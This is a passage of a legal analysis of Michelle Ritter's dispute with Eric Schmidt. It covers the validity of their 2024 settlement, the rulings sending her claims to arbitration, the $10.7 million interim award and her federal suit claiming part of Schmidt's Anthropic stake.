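Ritter's complaint of "extreme inequality of bargaining power" addresses only half of California's test for unconscionability. Courts ask whether the process was unfair, for instance because one side had no real choice or the other hid terms in the small print, and whether the terms themselves are unreasonably one-sided. A contract is unconscionable only if both are true, though somewhat harsh terms can be enough if the process was very unfair.

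Schmidt was worth tens of billions of dollars and controlled much of the money behind Steel Perlot, so Ritter has a fair argument about the process. The terms are harder to attack, at least for Anthropic. A court judges them as of the day the parties signed, and giving up about $9 million in a $14 million settlement would not have looked absurd. The result could differ if the settlement also took valuable companies away from her.

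In attacking the arbitration clause, Ritter can draw on a better-known test, from *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000). In that case, the California Supreme Court struck down an employer's clause that limited the damages employees could win and forced them to arbitrate while leaving the employer free to sue. Her ability to pay can also matter, since NDTV reports that she struggled to afford a $75,000 arbitration fee. In *Roldan v. Callahan & Blaine* (2013), an appeal court held that if people can't afford their share of the fees, the other side must either pay it or give up the right to arbitrate.

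Ritter opposed arbitration mainly under a federal law about sexual assault claims, MyNewsLA reports. Avoiding arbitration would let her bring her case before a judge, who would still have to decide whether she had released her claim to the 5%. Under the US Supreme Court's *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006), a court generally hears objections to the arbitration clause itself, while an arbitrator decides whether the rest of the contract is valid. The March 2026 order sending her state case to arbitration therefore doesn't mean that any release she signed is valid.

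### Giving back the money

Someone who cancels a settlement can't keep what they received under it. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Village Northridge Homeowners Association v. State Farm* (2010). A homeowners' association had accepted $1.5 million for earthquake damage, signed a release and later accused the insurer of fraud. It wanted to keep the money and sue for more, but the court said it had to cancel the release first.

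Ritter would not necessarily have to repay any settlement money in advance. Appell describes a January 2026 ruling about the Merchant of Tennis, a retailer that paid its workers more than $875,000 in about 954 separate settlements. The trial judge found that the workers could cancel the settlements because the company had obtained them by fraud or duress. An appeal court held that the workers could wait until the end of the case to repay the money, since the company had not shown that the delay would seriously harm it. The trial judge could then adjust the amount to be fair to both sides.

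If Schmidt has paid Ritter nothing, she would have little or no money to return on cancelling the settlement, but she would lose her right to whatever he owes her under it, and he would regain any claims against her that he had given up. With the 5% worth $750 million, even a 2% chance of winning it would be worth $15 million, as much as the payments to her and her parents combined. In December 2024, cancelling the settlement to pursue the 5% would have made no financial sense.

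## The lawsuits and the arbitration award

As far as anyone has reported, no judge or arbitrator has ruled on Ritter's claim to the 5%. A Los Angeles judge has sent her state case to arbitration, and an arbitrator has provisionally ordered her to pay Schmidt $10.7 million. Her federal suit, in which she challenges both the arbitration and the 2024 settlement, appears to still be open.

### The Los Angeles suit

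MyNewsLA reports that Ritter filed the state suit on 8 September 2025 to have the 2024 settlement set aside. Even if she had won, she would still have had to prove the alleged promise.

Ritter's amended complaint of November 2025 accused Schmidt of sexual assault and of spying on her. Schmidt denies both accusations, and the arbitrator, Beth Andrus, later found the assault accusation false in an interim award that Ritter is contesting. The accusations matter to Ritter's financial claim mainly because she based her argument for staying out of arbitration on them.

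The $100 million Ritter asked for in the amended complaint probably did not include the 5% of Schmidt's Anthropic stake. In September 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, so 5% of a 1% stake was worth about $92 million. That would have left only $8 million for Steel Perlot and everything else in the complaint. But plaintiffs can revise such figures later.

### Judge Small's ruling

Judge Michael Small granted Schmidt's request to enforce the arbitration agreement on 2 March 2026. Ritter, who represented herself at the hearing, relied mainly on the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act, a federal law of March 2022. It lets people who allege sexual assault or harassment go to court even if they have signed an arbitration agreement. But it covers only "predispute" agreements, those made before the dispute arose. Congress was thinking mostly of clauses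 in job contracts, which people sign with no particular dispute in mind. Someone who agrees to arbitrate an existing dispute has a better idea of what they are giving up.

Small found that Ritter's disputes over the alleged assault and harassment already existed when she signed the agreement in December 2024, so the law did not help her. According to Darmiento, she argued that Schmidt kept spying on her after she signed and that this was itself sexual harassment, which would make part of the dispute newer than the agreement. *Ex-Google CEO Wins Stay Of Sexual Assault, Surveillance Suit* (Varona, 2026) reports that Small pressed her on this point at the hearing. Small decided that the surveillance she alleged was not serious enough to count as harassment under the law.

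The start of a dispute can be hard to date. In *Kader v. Southern California Medical Center* (2024), a California appeal court let an employee avoid arbitration although the alleged harassment had started before he signed the agreement. The court found no sign that he had complained by then, so there was not yet a dispute. Ritter could make the same argument if she first accused Schmidt of assault after December 2024. But she would have to explain the declaration about consensual contact that she signed with the settlement, because lawyers rarely ask for such a statement unless someone has raised the subject. She had also accused Schmidt of surveillance in a request for a restraining order filed on 11 December 2024, six days before the date of the settlement's amendment, according to *31-year-old ex-mistress sues former Google CEO Eric Schmidt for stalking, abuse* (Ngo, 2025).

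The Recorder's *Judge Tells Michael Jackson Plaintiffs to Beat It Out of Court* (2026) describes a federal case against the Michael Jackson Company that raised the same question of timing. The plaintiffs say Jackson abused them as children. They told his estate in 2019, and that December they signed an agreement that paid them and required arbitration. They later argued that no dispute had arisen until 2024, when they told the estate they would challenge the agreement. In August 2026 Judge Hernán Vera held that the dispute arose in 2019, when they disclosed the alleged abuse and started negotiating.

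Vera's reason for sending the Jackson case to arbitration differed from Small's. The dispute was older than the 2022 law, which covers only disputes and claims that arise on or after 3 March 2022. But Vera's way of dating a dispute would help Schmidt if Ritter raised her accusations during their 2024 negotiations, because the dispute would then be older than the agreement they reached. Vera sits in the court where Ritter has filed her federal suit, though his ruling does not bind his colleagues.

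Small's ruling affects where Ritter would have to claim the 5%, but he did not decide whether Schmidt owes her anything. The Recorder lists as an open question whether the 2022 law keeps a whole case out of arbitration or only the assault and harassment claims. A California appeal court held in *Liu v. Miniso Depot* (2024) that the law keeps out the whole case. On that reading, if Ritter had won in March, she could have pursued her business claims in open court too, perhaps before a jury. She would now probably have to take a claim to the 5% to private arbitration, if the arbitration clause covers it.

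Small paused the case instead of dismissing it. He scheduled a status conference for 2 March 2027, when the two sides will tell him how the arbitration has gone. Before that date, they can still ask him to confirm an award or throw it out.

### The interim award

Andrus, a retired judge from Washington State, issued the interim award on 20 April 2026, according to the list of counts that Ritter published. The Page Six article that F&FW reposted gives the date as 29 April. The earlier date is more likely, because on 24 April Ritter was already asking a federal court to overturn the award. Andrus may also have issued a second decision.

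She ordered Ritter to pay $10.7 million in damages, according to the Miami Herald's *Ex-girlfriend of former Google CEO Eric Schmidt ordered to pay him*. She found that Ritter had defamed Schmidt by falsely, and with malice, accusing him of sexual assault and harassment. F&FW's headline describes Ritter as "charged" with extortion, but arbitration is a civil process and nobody has reported a criminal charge.

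The award came seven weeks after Small's ruling, which is very little time to hear the whole Los Angeles case. It more likely came from the arbitration that Schmidt had started earlier. In November 2025 his lawyer Patricia Glaser said that arbitration was about a business dispute, but the reported parts of the award are about defamation. Andrus may have ruled on the business dispute in passages that journalists did not quote, or left it for later. Ritter's claims from the Los Angeles case may not have been heard yet.

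None of the press accounts of the award mentions Anthropic or unpaid work. Ritter made the award public by attaching it to a declaration in the federal suit, and the New York Post's Page Six saw a copy. According to mako, the Post found no mention of the 5% in the court papers. If its reporters counted the award among those papers, Andrus did not mention the alleged promise in it.

The award could still hurt Ritter's claim, because much of the evidence for the 5% depends on her word. Ritter had signed a declaration that all contact had been consensual, and Andrus reasoned that either her later accusation was false or she had been willing to sign a false declaration for money. Either would damage her credibility as a witness to a private conversation about shares. If the claim to the 5% went to Andrus, Ritter would have to persuade someone who had already found that she made a false accusation.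 A jury might never learn of the award, since courts often keep another tribunal's findings from jurors.

Ritter says she was not allowed to give evidence, and that Schmidt's side used the arbitration to obtain damages against someone without a lawyer. Andrus wrote that Ritter had done "everything she could possibly do" to avoid being questioned under oath about the accusations.

The $10.7 million in damages is about 1.4% of the $750 million value of the 5%. If Ritter won the shares or their value, Schmidt could ask to deduct what she owed him, but she would still receive nearly the full amount. If she lost, the damages would take most of the $14 million from the settlement, assuming he has paid it. Interest on a California court judgment is generally 10% a year, which would add just over $1 million annually.

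### Whether the award is final

Page Six expected Andrus's final decision within a few weeks of 1 June and said the sum would probably rise. Arbitrators often issue an interim award that decides who has won, then deal with legal fees afterwards. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitrator Award Containing Clear Factual Error* describes an unrelated overtime case in which the arbitrator did this.

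By early December 2026, no final award in Ritter's case was publicly known, nor was any court order confirming one. Andrus may well have issued an award privately. Confirmation is harder to keep private because it requires a court, although judges can seal parts of the file.

Under California law, an arbitration award that no court has confirmed or overturned has the force of a written contract between the parties. Schmidt can't use the award to seize Ritter's money or property until a court turns it into a judgment.

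### Grounds for overturning it

A court that reviews an arbitration award does not ask whether the arbitrator reached the right result. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act lets a judge throw out an award only in these circumstances:

- Someone obtained it through corruption, fraud or other improper means.
- The arbitrator was corrupt or evidently biased.
- The arbitrator unfairly refused to postpone the hearing, refused to hear important evidence, or seriously harmed a party's rights by some other misconduct.
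- The arbitrator went beyond their powers, or failed to produce a final and definite award.

The US Supreme Court held in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008) that the parties cannot add to these grounds by contract.

A court may uphold an arbitration award even if the arbitrator made an obvious mistake. Jennifer Gates won unpaid overtime in an arbitration against VIP Mortgage. The two sides had agreed, with the arbitrator's approval, to pay their own legal costs on the company's counterclaims. More than a year later, the arbitrator apparently forgot this and awarded Gates legal fees without separating out the counterclaims. Neither side had reminded her. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers California, upheld the award, according to Proskauer's *VIP Mortg. Inc. v. Gates, 162 F.4th 1010 (9th Cir. 2025)* (2026). Ritter would therefore gain little by arguing that Andrus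 misjudged the facts or set the damages too high.

Ritter's complaint that Andrus did not let her give evidence is more promising. If Andrus refused to hear a willing witness on the central question, a court could overturn the award. But if Andrus excluded Ritter's testimony because Ritter had refused to answer questions from Schmidt's lawyers, a judge would probably see that as an ordinary penalty. Andrus's orders from before the hearing should show which of these happened.

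Ritter could also argue that Andrus had no authority over her. This may depend on an arbitration agreement dated 17 March 2022, which has received almost no press attention. The agreement is connected with Audem, a company Ritter founded as a student in May 2020, and is the subject of Count IV of the federal suit. Ritter says she never agreed to it. Small based his ruling on the agreement of December 2024. If Andrus's authority came from the March 2022 agreement instead, Small's reasoning would not automatically apply, because an agreement more than two years older could well predate the dispute. Ritter would then have a better argument under the 2022 law, at least for the parts of the case relating to assault or harassment.

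The 2022 agreement could also affect Ritter's claim to the 5%. Its text is not public, but if it was part of a wider contract about her work and pay, that contract might specify what she was supposed to get from Schmidt's investments. It would be awkward for her to rely on those terms while denying that she had agreed to the arbitration clause.

Ritter may have gone to court too early, because judges usually review only final awards. After a final award, the losing side has three months under the Federal Arbitration Act, or 100 days under California's statute, to ask a court to overturn it. The winner has one year to ask for confirmation under the federal act and four years under California's. If Andrus issued the final award in late June, Ritter's three months ended in late September, and she would have to persuade a judge that the request in her existing suit met the deadline.

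The federal court may not have the power to hear her challenge. In *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that a federal court does not gain the power to review an award just because the underlying dispute involved federal law. Ritter's suit also includes several federal claims, but the judge may decide that these don't give the court power to review the award either. This limit does not apply to Small's court.

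### When an award blocks later claims

A final arbitration award can stop the losing side from bringing the same claim again, even with new arguments. The arbitrator's decision on a single question, such as whether a contract is valid, may also bind the parties in a later case about something else. Once a court confirms an award, the award has much the same force as a judgment.

An award for defamation alone would probably not block Ritter's claim to the 5%. Schmidt sought damages for harm to his reputation, and Andrus could decide that claim without considering whether Schmidt had promised Ritter any Anthropic shares. But if Ritter had also made a claim to Andrus based on the alleged promise, and Andrus rejected it in a final award, Ritter almost certainly could not bring it again elsewhere.

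The outcome is less clear if Ritter could have raised the promise in the arbitration but chose not to. In court, a defendant who leaves out a closely related claim against the plaintiff can lose the right to bring it later. Whether this also happens in arbitration depends largely on what the parties agreed and which rules the arbitrator followed.

A finding that the 2024 settlement is valid would hurt Ritter's claim to the Anthropic money more than the $10.7 million award. Schmidt could use the finding to stop her from challenging the settlement again, and any release in the settlement would stand. Andrus relied on the declaration that Ritter signed with the settlement, but may have used it only as evidence of what Ritter had once sworn, which she could do without deciding whether the settlement as a whole is binding.

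A decision in one court can also affect a case in the other. John McEnery asked a state judge to overturn an arbitration award while he had a federal case pending, according to a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He apparently made the same arguments in both courts, and the state judge turned him down in February 2024. Federal courts generally have to give a state judgment the same effect it would have in that state. If Small confirmed a final award against Ritter, the federal judge might have little left to decide about the award.

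### The federal suit

Ritter filed *Ritter v. Schmidt*, number 2:26-cv-04383, in Los Angeles on 24 April 2026, again without a lawyer. Most of the public detail comes from the website that presents her side. But Law360's *Celia H. Spalding (Los Angeles, CA)*, a profile of a Glaser Weil lawyer, lists a case with the same name, court and date. Glaser Weil represents Schmidt and is also a defendant, so at least one defence lawyer seems to have joined the case.

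The site lists twelve defendants: Schmidt, Hillspire, Google, Wells Fargo, KPMG, Glaser Weil and its partner Craig Marcus, the financial company Knova, the publicist Matthew Hiltzik and his firm, an Estonian company called Rulta, and Natalya Thakur. Anthropic is not among them. Ritter also left room to name up to fifty more people or companies later.

Much of the suit has nothing to do with Anthropic. Ritter's fifteen counts include allegations of computer hacking, defamation, misleading copyright notices and a false statement by a bank about closing an account. None of the counts is for breach of contract, although the site places Hillspire at the centre of the "contractual and fiduciary claims". Only one count mentions fiduciary duty, the duty to put someone else's interests first, and it accuses Schmidt's lawyers of helping another person to breach that duty.

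In Count VI, Ritter asks the court to cancel the 2024 settlement. This could help her claim to the 5% more than any other count, because cancellation would remove any release. But the federal judge may never decide it. Small has already sent her earlier attempt to cancel the same agreement to arbitration, where such questions normally belong. To keep the question in court, Ritter would first have to defeat the arbitration clause. She tries to do this in Count V by asking for a declaration under the 2022 law that Small found did not apply.

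If Ritter won count XIII, the court would overturn the interim award. That would cancel the damages and might let her take her case to a different arbitrator, but it would not give her any Anthropic shares. Besides section 10, she cites the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. Those amendments restrict the government, and courts generally do not treat a private arbitrator as part of it.

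Ritter asks for pay only in Count XV, which presumably covers the unpaid work "related to Anthropic" that ynet mentions. Elijah Reinhardt's declaration about her role would support this claim. But she relies on three sections of California's Labor Code, which mostly protect employees, so she would probably have to show that she worked for Schmidt or Hillspire and was not just helping her partner.

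California's test for employment would help her somewhat. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the business can show, among other things, that the work was outside its usual activities, and arranging investments is a usual activity for a family office. Hillspire could reply that it never hired her, or that she did the work in New York, where California's wage laws might not apply.

Section 218 of the code concerns suits for unpaid wages. The 5% could conceivably count as wages, since California defines the term broadly. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the state's Supreme Court treated company stock as wages when a broker received it as part of his pay, although he lost because he had resigned before he was entitled to keep it. Ritter would still have to prove that Schmidt promised her the 5% as pay and that she had done everything needed to earn it.

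Her count also cites section 970, which forbids employers from using knowingly false statements about the work or pay to get someone to move to, from or within California for a job, and sets double damages as the penalty. The section would fit the alleged promise if Schmidt had used it to persuade Ritter to move to Los Angeles and never meant to keep it, but no public account reports this. The remaining section, 1102.5, protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking and has no obvious connection to the Anthropic shares.

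Timing is a serious problem for count XV. Workers in California usually have three years to claim unpaid wages, or four if they also sue under the state's unfair competition law. If Schmidt owed Ritter ordinary pay for work that ended in May 2021, even the four-year period expired in May 2025, almost a year before she filed the federal suit. As with an oral contract, she would need to show that the money became due later.

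She would also have to add the alleged promise to her complaint. A plaintiff in federal court can usually amend once without permission early in a case. After that, the plaintiff needs the other side's consent or the judge's permission. Judges give permission fairly freely, especially to people without lawyers. No known amendment mentions the 5%.

In April 2026 the site listed only four filings, all from the first day: the complaint, a cover sheet, a notice of interested parties and the summonses. Ritter later filed at least the declaration with the award attached. The Miami Herald described the suit as pending on 2 June, and the Israeli accounts of 11 November refer to it without mentioning a ruling. No decision, motion or amended complaint from June to early December has been widely reported.

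It is also unclear which defendants Ritter has served with the suit. She had 90 days to do so, until 23 July, unless the judge gave her more time. In the Los Angeles case she named Google as a defendant but had not served it by March 2026, so the company never had to respond. If she has served Schmidt, his lawyers have probably asked the federal judge to send her claims to arbitration, as they did successfully in Los Angeles. If the judge agrees, an arbitrator may decide whether the settlement is valid and whether Schmidt owes Ritter anything for her work on Anthropic.
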